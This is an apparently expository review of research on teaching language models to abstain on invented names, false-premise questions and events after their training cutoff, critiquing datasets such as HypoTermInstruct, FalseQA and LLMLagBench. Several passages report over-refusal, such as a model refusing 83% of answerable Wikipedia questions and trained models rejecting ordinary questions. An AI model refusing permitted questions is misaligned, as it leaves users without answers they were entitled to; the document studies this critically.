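The effect was extreme in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. With its reasoning set to low, it wrongly accepted 4.7% of a sample of invented entities when asked whether they existed, but gave an answer for 80.4% when asked where they were or took place. Training examples should therefore include many questions that presuppose the invented thing, because a model that answers the direct question correctly can still fail these.

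Jung and Gonen also report that GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less with medium reasoning than with low. The comparison is doubtful because they scored only completed responses, and at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before answering. It completed about a quarter of its responses to questions about where a term originated.

Larger models were not reliably better. On questions about the place of an invented entity, Qwen 3 hallucinated on 16% with 14 billion parameters and 43% with 32 billion. Llama 3 hallucinated on 4% with 8 billion and 36% with 70 billion. On Bang and colleagues' swapped names, Llama 3.1 accepted 20% with 8 billion parameters and 41% with 70 billion, but only 11% with 405 billion.

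Training on a specialist subject gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. A medical and a legal version of Mistral 7B both did worse than the original.

A model can also have a low rate because it refuses many questions of any kind. The models that abstained most often on invented names in PhantomBench also tended to abstain more on well-known real ones. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest average in the table above, but when Bang and colleagues gave it questions from Wikipedia articles, it refused 83% of them. GPT-4o refused 4% of the same questions and accepted 66% of the swapped names.

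Post-training seems to give models some ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Across UnknownBench, which also contains questions with false premises, Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-2 7B refused unanswerable and answerable questions at nearly the same rate, 7.4% and 7.1%. The chat version refused 25.5% of the unanswerable questions and 10.1% of the answerable ones. GPT-4 did best among the models they tested in 2023, refusing 65.1% and 12.1%.

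How the names are made up also affects how hard they are to reject. All 13 models in HalluLens accepted species and medicine names made by recombining real ones more often than businesses, events and brands invented by language models, although the paper's discussion states the reverse. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the invented ones, and Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% and 10%. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since a two-part Latin name looks like a species whether or not the model has seen it in training, while a bookshop in Hong Kong could have almost any name. But the gap is large enough to suggest that recombining real names produces harder training examples than asking a language model to invent names.

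A response can also decline the question and still make something up. One of PhantomBench's imaginary events is a "Delta Air train crash". Qwen 3 8B correctly responded that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then described a Delta flight delayed by a train derailment near Atlanta, which was false. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Of those 23, 11 contained false information. Target responses that offer related facts, as phi-4's refusals could, therefore need fact-checking too.

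### Invented names and rare real ones

Developers train a model on invented names so that it will abstain more often on real things it has little information about. Jung and Gonen tested whether models already respond similarly to both. They correlated abstention rates on invented names with the rates on rare real names (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) and common real names (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the correlation was 0.755 for rare names and 0.322 for common names.

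Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. With common names, they more often treated the thing as real but responded that the question didn't apply to it, for instance because an abstract concept has no location.

These results support using invented names to predict which models will guess about obscure subjects, but they are weaker support for training on those names. The correlation shows that models which often abstain on invented names also tend to abstain on obscure subjects, but an abstention that is right for an invented disease may be wrong for a rare one that the model can describe. Jung and Gonen also didn't train any models, so their results can't show whether teaching a model to reject invented names changes how it responds to rare ones.

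### HypoTermInstruct

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel turned their 676 verified terms into a training set, HypoTermInstruct. Each unknown example combines an invented term with a real one. One example is a question about how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". The model should explain what it can about publicity and decline only the part about the flux. The answerable counterparts contain only real terms.

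GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1-405B wrote the target answers. Their prompt defined the real term, marked the invented one as unknown, and told them to explain the real term before admitting that they had no information about the other. An automatic filter then kept an answer only if it met three conditions:

- it mentioned both terms;
- it acknowledged that the invented term doesn't exist;
- it didn't deny that the real term exists.

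The filter left 31,487 answers to 11,151 questions. The final dataset has one answer per question and rotates among the three writers.

The second condition is stronger than the searches justify. But the paper's sample target contains only the claim "I do not have information" about the term, which the searches do support. The judge presumably counted this as acknowledging that the term doesn't exist, though other targets may contain an explicit denial.

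The rest of the answer is less safe to train on because it consists of facts about the real term, written by models far larger than the ones that would be trained. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did not check whether the small models could recall these facts. If they couldn't, training on the answer would teach them to guess about the real term while teaching them to abstain on the invented one.

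### What the training changed

To measure the effect, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-4B. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The control data was a mixture of 68,856 examples from seven ordinary instruction datasets. For the experimental data, they replaced about 13% of this mixture with 8,961 HypoTermInstruct examples, keeping the total unchanged. They trained each of the four starting models on both versions of the data with 100 random combinations of settings, for a total of 400 pairs, or 800 runs.

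The table gives the median difference within the pairs, in percentage points. The HypoTerm score measures how well a model handles the invented terms. FActScore measures the share of correct claims in generated biographies of real people. The safety score comes from AILuminate, a set of harmful requests.

| Starting model | HypoTerm score | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
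| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3-4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3-4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The improvements in the HypoTerm score and FActScore were statistically significant for all four starting models, but Gemma's HypoTerm score rose by about 25 points and Llama's by about one point or less. The learning rates spanned a factor of a thousand, so some runs must have hardly changed the model, which pulls the medians towards zero. That alone doesn't explain the difference between Gemma and Llama, because both were trained with the same range of settings.

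The HypoTerm score also depends on the form of the answer, because it uses the same conditions as the filter. An answer that ignores the invented term fails, even if it makes no false claim about it. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1-405B, the best of 15 models without the training, scored only 20.66%, although it accepted just 2–11% of the invented names in HalluLens. On these questions, the training made Gemma's answers 42–49% longer but barely lengthened Llama's. Gemma may have gained partly because its longer answers mentioned both terms more often.

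FActScore is a better test of whether what the model learned applies to real people, and the median gain there was below one point. In the paper's example, Llama wrote a biography of the singer Liam Payne. After control training, it invented an acting career for him and made 49 claims, about 10% of them correct. After training with HypoTermInstruct, it stopped after 12 claims, 83% of them correct. But this example comes from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, so it shows the best case.

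Becker and colleagues got a much larger effect on requests about real people without adding any questions about invented names. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes claims that the base model can't recall consistently from ordinary training answers, and it may turn an answer into a refusal if too little remains. After this training, Qwen 3 4B declined to write 252 of 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and it became better at refusing UnknownBench's unanswerable questions. However, the number of supported claims in the biographies fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The comparison with the HypoTermInstruct experiments is rough because the models and training data differ, but it suggests that the content of the other training answers may matter more than a small share of invented terms.

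Training on HypoTermInstruct had modest drawbacks. The fall in MMLU was statistically significant for only two of the four starting models. Safety fell significantly for both base models but not for the instruction-tuned ones. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that this happened because the dataset, which contains no refusals of harmful requests, teaches a model to help whenever it has the knowledge. They expect later safety training to repair the loss, but they didn't test this.

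Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also looked for over-refusal on the questions with only real terms. The share of responses that claimed to have no information rose by 0.1–0.2 points for Llama and 1.4–1.8 points for Gemma. The share that mentioned none of the terms, which they call "silent refusals", fell by 1.7–5.2 points, and they conclude that the training made the models more responsive overall. But a good answer doesn't have to repeat the words of the question, and every target in HypoTermInstruct repeated them, so the fall may reflect a change in wording. In that case, the small rise in direct refusals is the more reliable result. These questions also used terms from the same kind of everyday topics as the training data, so the test doesn't measure whether the models became too cautious about obscure real names.

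### What changed inside the models

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel also looked for evidence of a general skill by training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activations whether a term was real or invented. The probes were more accurate after the fine-tuning, especially in the later layers. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations. The direction for real versus invented terms was almost at right angles to those for easy versus hard questions and for harmful versus harmless requests (average cosines within about 0.02 of zero). The researchers conclude that a model can learn to admit ignorance without losing knowledge or the ability to recognise harmful requests.

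The better probes are reasonable evidence that the models represent the difference more clearly. The angles are weaker evidence, because almost any two directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Llama 3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. Most of the reported averages are about this large, so unrelated directions could explain them. The model also may not use a probe's direction when it responds.

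A second analysis tracked each model's most likely next word from layer to layer. For the text "Liam James Payne is an English singer, songwriter, and", this word was "actor" in both the control model and the HypoTermInstruct model shortly before the last layer. The control model kept "actor", while the HypoTermInstruct model switched to "musician". A similar late effect seems to have hurt the HypoTermInstruct model on a law question from MMLU, where the control model switched to "not" and reached the correct answer but the HypoTermInstruct model did not switch. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel treat these cases only as illustrations, because the models' long answers diverge, making it hard to tie a general behaviour to a change in one early word.

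Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel explain the gap between Gemma and Llama by the weights that LoRA added. In Gemma, HypoTermInstruct mainly changed the part of each layer that passes on the results of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words, while in Llama it changed nearly every part. They argue that Llama had to spread the new behaviour across a small set of added weights that also had to learn everything else, which left less room for each. This fits the results, but with only two models, many other differences could explain the gap. Full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, would test the idea, but they leave that to future work, along with larger models and the effect of later preference training or RL.

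## Real subjects asked about attributes they cannot have

"What is the boiling point of the Treaty of Westphalia?" has no answer. The treaty is real, but only substances have boiling points. This is a type mismatch, a question that joins a familiar subject to an attribute that only another kind of thing can have. Because the question contains no invented names, a model can't learn to spot it by looking for strange ones, and a developer doesn't need to search the web to prove that a name is unused.

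### Why no direct answer is true

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, break questions down into triples of subject, predicate and object. "How many eyes does the sun have?" presupposes the triple "sun, has property, eye", which is false, so the question has a false premise. "Does the sun have eyes?" doesn't presuppose the triple, so it is an ordinary question with the answer "no".

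The question about the treaty likewise assumes that the treaty has a boiling point. It doesn't, so any temperature would be a wrong answer from any model, and no later discovery will change that. The argument is weaker for questions that ask how many. "None" is a true answer to the question about the sun's eyes, so a refusal would be a worse target than "none". Temperatures, dates and places are safer attributes because "none" isn't one of their values.

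A premise can also be false when the subject is the kind of thing that could have the attribute. "Who was Isaac Newton's wife?" is an example, because a man can have a wife but Newton never married. The builder therefore has to check the particular fact. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses such premises, including that Elon Musk is the president of Stanford University and that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 generated them, and a manual review had to confirm that each contained a false and verifiable claim. Even so, one of them is that GPT-4 has 10 trillion parameters, and OpenAI did not publish the number when it released the model. Phi-4's bogus questions, which swap one person, date or place for another, usually need the same check.

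A premise that the evidence doesn't support may still be true. *NeoQA* (2025), a benchmark about fictional news events, uses a language model to write questions with false premises. The prompt requires each premise to contradict the source text, and the model must output the sentence it contradicts.

A missing database entry does not prove that a question has no answer. If Wikidata lists no wife for Newton, he may have been single, or nobody may have filled in the field. Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022), in *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, created such gaps on purpose. They started with GrailQA, a set of questions about the database Freebase, and deleted entries from Freebase until a third of the questions had no answer left in it. In their example, deleting the fact that C. Manning works at Stanford makes a question about it unanswerable from the database, even though he still works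 there.

That test is sensible for a system that can only query the database. Zhao, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Question Answering with Subgraph Ranking and Joint-Scoring*, likewise call a question answerable if and only if one of its facts is in the database. A language model may have learned the fact elsewhere, so the label "unanswerable" could be wrong for it. Patidar and colleagues allow for this with a lenient version of their scoring that accepts either the deleted answer or "no answer".

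### Generating mismatches from Wikidata

Wikidata stores most of its facts as triples and calls the relation in the middle a property. Many properties have a subject type constraint, a rule about which kinds of thing can have them. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Subject class* gives the example of date of birth, which requires a human or an animal. Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata*, counted 1,456 properties with such a constraint, leaving out those that only hold identifiers from other databases. A developer can turn the constraints into questions as follows:

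1. Choose a property and list the classes that its constraint allows. For date of birth, these are humans and animals.
2. Add every subclass. A skyscraper, for instance, satisfies a constraint that requires a building.
3. Sample a well-known subject outside all of these classes, such as the Pacific Ocean.
4. Discard the subject if the constraint lists it as an exception or if Wikidata records a value for it anyway.
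5. Fill a template: "What is the Pacific Ocean's date of birth?"
6. Add two answerable counterparts. One asks for the date of birth of a person, such as Marie Curie, and the other asks for something the ocean does have, such as its greatest depth.

Both counterparts are needed, because a model trained with only the first could learn to reject every question about oceans, and one trained with only the second could learn to reject every question about dates of birth. Some examples should also be instructions, such as "Write a paragraph on how scientists measured the treaty's boiling point", because *Knowing but Not Correcting* reports that routine task requests make a model less likely to offer corrections.

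Wikidata's constraints are an imperfect guide to which attributes a subject can have. *Wikidata on MARS* (2020) explains that they add nothing directly to the meaning of the data and only signal that something is questionable. When a recorded fact breaks a constraint, either the fact is wrong or the constraint is too narrow. Shenoy and colleagues found violations in 0.08% of the facts under mandatory type constraints, 0.76% under normal ones and 20% under suggested ones. Most violations involved a few properties, so a developer can avoid many of them by skipping those properties and the suggested constraints.

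The property "towards" was one of the worst cases. Its constraint allows only transport stops, but none of the 64 subjects that had the property was a transport stop. Of these, 28 were veins, and editors had used "towards" to record where their blood flows. A generator that relied on the constraint could produce "Towards which vein does the subclavian vein lead?" and label it unanswerable, although the answer is the brachiocephalic vein. Step 4 would catch the veins with a recorded value but miss any whose value editors had not yet entered.

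A subject's recorded type can also be wrong. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, report many incorrect statements and contradictions, including items placed in two classes that should share no members. Editors also confuse "is an example of" with "is a subclass of", and Shenoy and colleagues found nearly half a million such cases. Either error can break the chain of classes that step 2 follows, so a subject that belongs to an allowed type seems not to.

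A stricter version of step 3 would require the subject to belong to a class that cannot overlap with the allowed classes. If Wikidata lists a subject as an ocean, that is evidence that it has no date of birth, whereas a subject not listed as human may have an incomplete entry.

### Impossible questions that have answers

Even with perfect data, a question that the types rule out can have an answer in ordinary language. Countries have no literal date of birth, but the answer to "When was the United States born?" is 1776. Asked who the father of modern chemistry was, many people would name Antoine Lavoisier. Someone asked for the boiling point of the Cold War might reasonably choose the Cuban Missile Crisis, because "boiling point" also has a figurative meaning. Asking for the temperature in degrees Celsius removes that reading.

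Shared names cause a similar problem. A generator may sample the planet Mercury and ask for the boiling point of "Mercury", which is also the name of a metal that boils at about 357 °C. The template can avoid this by naming the type, as in "the planet Mercury". Otherwise, the generator has to check whether anything with the same name belongs to an allowed class.

Fiction gives many things attributes that their real counterparts lack. Shenoy and colleagues show a constraint on occupation that allows for this by including fictional characters, animals and robots as well as people. A constraint that allowed only humans and animals to have a date of birth would exclude Harry Potter, whose birthday is 31 July. Hu and colleagues include questions that mix up fictional worlds, such as one about the villain who fought Harry Potter in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. That question's premise is false only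 because it names the wrong books.

General rules about types can also have exceptions. Hu and colleagues use "How far can a fish walk on the street?" as an example of an action the subject can't perform, but the walking catfish crawls across roads.

Most of these problems become rarer as the subject and attribute become less related, but the examples also become less useful. A current model probably needs no training to reject a question about a treaty's boiling point. "Who is the president of the United Kingdom?" is closer to a mistake a user might make, since many countries have presidents. But its label is less secure, because it would change if the country became a republic.

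### What the model should answer

"I don't know the boiling point of the Treaty of Westphalia" implies that the treaty has one. A model usually has the knowledge it needs to reject such a question. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, it said yes, but it said no when they asked whether tigers lay eggs. The model had the relevant fact and didn't use it, so training it to answer "I don't know" to the first question would teach it that it lacks knowledge it has.

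A better target is "A treaty has no boiling point", which gives no temperature but tells the user that none exists. *CREPE* (2022) argues that models can answer questions with false presuppositions in general this way, by identifying and correcting the presupposition. It found false presuppositions in 25% of questions from online forums, so the skill has practical uses, although few of those questions are likely to be as absurd as the one about the treaty.

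The target should be short because a longer one might include facts about the treaty that the model can't recall. The builder should first ask the model whether a treaty has a boiling point and drop the example if the model answers incorrectly.

Errors are also easier to detect when the target states why a question is unanswerable, because a system can decline for the wrong reason and a bare "I don't know" would hide that. Patidar and colleagues trained TIARA, a system that turns questions into database queries, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Its final responses to the unanswerable ones scored 86.8 out of 100, but it produced the right query, or correctly indicated that no query was possible, for only 52.3% of them.

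### FalseQA and later training

Hu and colleagues built FalseQA, an early training set for false premises. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions and explained what was wrong with each. They also wrote a second version of each question, changed as little as possible to make the premise true, to keep a model from recognising the faulty questions by their style. For example, a request for software developed by Edison became a request for software developed by Bill Gates.

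More than half of the questions are close to type mismatches. They give a subject a property it lacks (23%) or an action it can't perform (20%), or they concern something that can't exist, such as human wings (11%). Another 8% contain a historical error, as in "When did Zuckerberg start Google?"

The questions vary in quality. One asks why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen, which is at least partly true. Another asks about a tennis match in the 1200s, with the explanation that modern tennis did not exist in the 12th century, but the 1200s were the 13th century. The version of this question with a true premise asks about the French Open in 2021, so the edit changed much more than the premise.

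MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, had the best results. Hu and colleagues trained it to begin its response with "tricky question" or "true question", then give an explanation or an answer. They also tested it on ARC-DA, a set of ordinary questions. In some runs they mixed a small number of ARC-DA questions into the training data, a method called data replay.

| Training | False premises caught | ARC-DA questions called tricky | ARC-DA answer score (F1) |
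|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs with replay | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| 1,187 pairs with replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

Every faulty question in the training data had an answerable counterpart, but without replay the model still rejected many ordinary questions. Replay nearly eliminated these rejections and, with the full data, restored most of the lost answer quality. Closely matched counterparts are therefore not enough to prevent over-refusal, and the training set also needs the kinds of questions users normally ask.

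Hu and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and that training only activated it. The small amount of training data supports this, since 256 pairs can't contain most of the facts the test questions depend on. But before the training, MACAW answered "Yes" when they asked it directly whether tigers lay eggs. Afterwards it answered correctly, which could mean that the training brought out a fact it already had or made it more likely to deny odd claims. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish what a model truly knows. They also note that their best accuracy, 87.1%, leaves a lot of room for improvement on questions people find easy.

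These models are now very old, and Hu and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT handled such questions well. The lesson about mixing in ordinary questions is probably more relevant to current models than the scores are.

Later work reduced the need for human writers. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, the model being trained starts from five hand-written pairs and rewrites 588 answerable questions to give them false premises. One of the five pairs changes a question about the fruit on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy into one about the animal there. The model then writes a response that points out the error and rates how much the new question and response differ from the originals. Only those that differ enough become training data. This filter doesn't test whether the premise is false, so it could keep a question about the trophy's metal, which differs a lot from the one about the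 fruit but has an answer.

The results for incorrect questions were mixed. LLaMA-2 7B's score for detecting them rose on two test sets, from 0.49 to 0.57 on the first and from 0.33 to 0.64 on the second. The score for Vicuna 7B, another early open model, fell from 0.64 to 0.57 on the first set and rose from 0.65 to 0.75 on the second. The paper nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent across all types of question. Each set has only 80 incorrect questions, so modest changes in either direction are weak evidence.

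*Judge Before Answer* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. Its automated pipeline produces false-premise questions at three levels with 13 subtypes, and it uses a reinforcement method to train models to recognise them. It concludes that these models need specialised training for the task. This conclusion may not apply to text-only models, because a question about the colour of a hat that nobody in a picture is wearing tests perception as well as knowledge.

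Becker and colleagues provide indirect evidence that catching a false premise is a different skill from admitting ignorance. Recall Rewrite, their filter for claims that the base model can't recall, adds no false-premise questions. It raised Qwen 3 4B's F1 score on invented concepts from 56.4 to 68.8, but on FalseQA only from 67.4 to 68.7. The trained model refused 64% of the FalseQA questions with false premises, up from 57%. Its precision fell, which implies that its refusal rate on questions with true premises rose from about 12% to about 23%. The training made the model refuse more often without making it much better at distinguishing false premises from true ones. This would be expected if the model can already recall that tigers don't lay eggs and fails only to check the question against that fact.

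## Events after the training data ends

A model cannot recall an event that happened after the newest document in its training data. A developer can therefore use the dates of such events to label questions about them "unknown", without testing the model or searching a text collection for an invented name. The questions are also realistic. They have real answers, users often ask about recent news, and nothing in the wording shows that the model lacks the answer.

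Let T be the date of the newest document from any stage of training, and E the date on which the answer became public. The "I don't know" label is correct if E is later than T and nobody could have confidently predicted the answer by T. This is hard to check because published cutoffs are often a poor guide to what a model can recall, and many facts about the future are certain years in advance.

### Why a stated cutoff is not a sharp line

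In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is high when a model predicts a text badly. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

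Three models trained on the Pile, a collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best matched Wikipedia as of that month, as expected. But the RedPajama model best matched versions from 2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023. The researchers found two causes in the training data. New web crawls contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses slightly different versions of a page, so old versions can outnumber the new one. One Falcon model matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, because other sites had copied the articles.

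These results show which version of a text a model fits best, but a model that fits the 2019 version may still have learned some facts from 2022. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested recall directly by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They told the models to respond "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Another model scored each response from 0 to 2. They then used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's average score dropped.

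| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Dates of the drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pretraining data ended in early 2023 and that later training added a limited amount of newer text. This is possible, but the averages of five models from four developers first dropped within the same two weeks of February 2023. A change in question difficulty, or in web text that all four developers used, seems at least as likely to explain the first drop.

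A model's size also affects when its score drops. Gemma 3 4B's score dropped in January 2024, four months before the 27B version's, presumably because a small model retains less about events that few documents mention.

The developer's figure for a model's cutoff is more reliable than the model's own answer. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, two years before its score dropped. A builder who used these dates would label as unknown one or two years of events that may be in the models' training data.

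### Leaving a margin on both sides

If the training data contains newer text than the builder realises, some of the "unknown" labels will be wrong. The model will also fail some of the questions meant to be answerable if the data has less text about events just before the cutoff. A builder should therefore leave a gap in time between the events used for the two groups of questions.

Suppose the newest web page in a model's pretraining data dates from 30 June 2025, and the later stages use text written up to 31 October 2025. T is then 31 October, even if the developer publishes a cutoff of June. Adding three months allows for documents with missing or incorrect dates, so the unknown examples start in February 2026. The counterparts should come from at least a year before the end of the pretraining data, since GPT-OSS-120B's recall dropped ten months before its declared cutoff.

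| Date of the event | Use |
|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Answerable counterpart, if the model answers correctly when tested |
| July 2024 to January 2026 | Leave out, or label by sampling the model's responses |
| February 2026 or later | Unknown example, if nobody could have predicted the answer |

These margins are a judgement, and a builder with good records could shorten them. Someone working with another developer's open model may have no records, but can safely use the release date as T, because the weights cannot contain anything written after they were released. The release date is less reliable for a model offered only through a company's servers, because the company may update the model later.

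The builder must also date each question by the event it asks about, not by the article it came from. Pęzik and colleagues rejected one question that came from an April 2022 article but asked which horse won the 2021 Grand National. They kept another that is dated 3 April 2024 in their paper but asks about a performance at the 2022 Grammy Awards. That date may be a misprint, but an automated pipeline that relied on it would treat a two-year-old event as new.

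### Outcomes a model can know in advance

Some questions about events after the training data ends have answers that were available earlier. Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draft 8,415 questions from news articles, then checked them by hand because some were trivial, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They kept questions with unpredictable answers, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died.

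For a model whose training data ends in October 2025, suitable responses might look like this:

| Question | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| On what date does Easter Sunday fall in 2030? | 21 April, which follows from the calendar |
| Where will the 2028 Summer Olympics be held? | Los Angeles, according to the plans as of October 2025 |
| Who is the British monarch in June 2026? | Charles III as of October 2025, and probably still |
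| Will the next US president be a Democrat? | An estimate of the probability, with reasons |
| Who won the 2028 US presidential election? | I don't know, because it comes after my training data |

Abstention would be a poor target for the first four questions. The monarch question becomes harder as the date gets further away, and for 2080 the model should decline to name anyone. A forecast is useful if the response labels it as one, so training a model to refuse every question about the future would remove that skill.

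*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for wording responses about events after the cutoff. A response may state that an event was scheduled, planned, announced or expected if people knew this by the cutoff, but not that the event has happened or that someone has won, opened or released something.

In the paper's example, a model describes the Tokyo Olympics as of 1 January 2020. It can say that organisers planned the opening ceremony for 24 July 2020, but not that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because the relay was still in the future. The claim about the relay also turned out to be false, because the pandemic delayed it by a year. The paper's critique doesn't mention this, but it is the best argument for the rule, because "was scheduled to begin" would have stayed true.

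### Training a model to criticise answers by date

Ding and colleagues built this rule into a training method for a related problem, getting a model to answer as if the date were earlier than it is. This would allow, for example, a fair test of an investment strategy on past data. The model has often learned the later facts and must answer without them, so "I don't know" is true only as of the imagined date.

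Their argument against ordinary SFT is that an answer isn't right or wrong by itself. The claim that Elon Musk acquired Twitter is acceptable with a cutoff in 2023 but not with one in 2020. A model trained only on acceptable answers never sees a violation or learns why it is one. Their method, temporal critique fine-tuning (TCFT), works as follows:

1. The researchers take a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer. One question asks for the date on which rescuers freed a football team from a flooded cave in Thailand, with a cutoff of 10 June 2018. The candidate answer is 10 July 2018.
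2. GPT-5.4 writes a critique. Here it explains that the rescue had not happened by the cutoff and that the model should have responded "I don't know". The critique ends with a verdict of "right" or "wrong".
3. The model being trained learns to reproduce the critique when given the question, cutoff and answer.
4. At test time, the model answers new questions directly, without writing a critique.

Each event had 12 versions of the question. The cutoff was 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. The instruction either explicitly restricted the information or used a phrase such as "Assume today is", and it came either before or after the question.

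The evaluation used two Qwen2.5 models and two tests. In the first test, the model had to give the date of an event after the cutoff, and a correct date counted as a leak. In the second, it had to list facts about a topic, and the scores were the share of claims that relied on information from after the cutoff and the share that were accurate as of the cutoff.

| Model | Training | Dates leaked | Claims leaked | Accurate claims |
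|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TCFT | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | SFT | 20.75% | 16.32% | 71.01% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TCFT | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

The fall in leaked dates is limited evidence of improvement. Every event in that test came after the cutoff, so the test can't detect over-refusal. A model that always responded "I don't know" would score a perfect 0%, and so would one that invented wrong dates.

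The results on lists of facts are better evidence, because accuracy rose while leaks fell. When the critiques checked only whether claims were true, the 7B model's leaks rose to 22.01% and its accuracy fell to 61.78%, about the same as without training. The comparison with the cutoff therefore seems to matter. Part of the gain may still come from safer claims. In the paper's example about Emma Watson, the trained model's five facts include that she was 20 years old and a British actress.

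### A simulated future with its own cutoff

A dataset built from real news can cover only the events that have happened since a model's training data ended, and later models will soon learn about them. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a fictional future for *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, mainly to teach models new facts. They added abstention examples so that a model that had learned about one future typhoon wouldn't invent details about others.

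ParallelEvents is a fictional timeline that runs from 2030 to 2035. A language model took the Wikidata record of a real event and wrote a fictional one with the same structure, such as a typhoon with a location, a wind speed and a flood it caused. Known facts about the real future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament, stayed the same. Two annotators looked for contradictions, such as two disasters at the same place and time. They discarded and regenerated about 27% of the events and edited 35% of the entities in the events they accepted. The final set has 41 events, including natural disasters, elections and the 2034 football World Cup.

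GPT-4.1 then wrote news articles and preference pairs about these events, and the researchers trained three small models on them. In the simulation, the training data ends in December 2035. Some of the pairs ask about further invented events that the articles don't cover, split roughly evenly by date:

| Date of the uncovered event | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–2035 | The model has no record of such an event | A confident answer with made-up details |
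| 2036 or later | The event comes after the model's cutoff of December 2035 | A confident answer with made-up details |

Each target gives the right reason for abstaining, and neither denies that the event happened.

Other pairs teach the model when not to abstain. If the articles do cover an event, the rejected response is sometimes an abstention that cites the cutoff or the lack of a record. These questions closely resemble the ones on which the model should abstain. They concern the same years and kinds of event, and differ mainly in whether the model has learned about the event.

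In the final training data, 30% of the pairs concerned covered events, 20% taught abstention and 50% came from a general preference dataset. Zheng and colleagues measured abstention on 258 unanswerable questions before and after inserting 542 facts:

| Model | Before training | Trained on events only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.01% | 68.99% | 83.33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.13% | 62.79% | 65.89% |
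| Gemma 3 4B | 66.67% | 72.48% | 74.81% |

Llama's gain is six questions, which is too few to mean much, while Olmo abstained on 29 fewer than before. The test also includes questions about over-specific details of covered events, so the scores don't isolate what the models learned about dates.

However, the comparison with the untrained model hides most of the effect. In a smaller experiment with 150 facts, Llama abstained on 82.86% of the unanswerable questions before training and on 1.43% after training on the news articles alone. The full method brought the rate back to 82.86%, although another table in the paper gives 70% for what seems to be the same method. The percentages fit a test of only 70 questions, but a fall from 58 abstentions to one is far too large to be chance. Learning about some events in 2030–2035 made the model answer questions about others, and the preference training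 largely reversed this.

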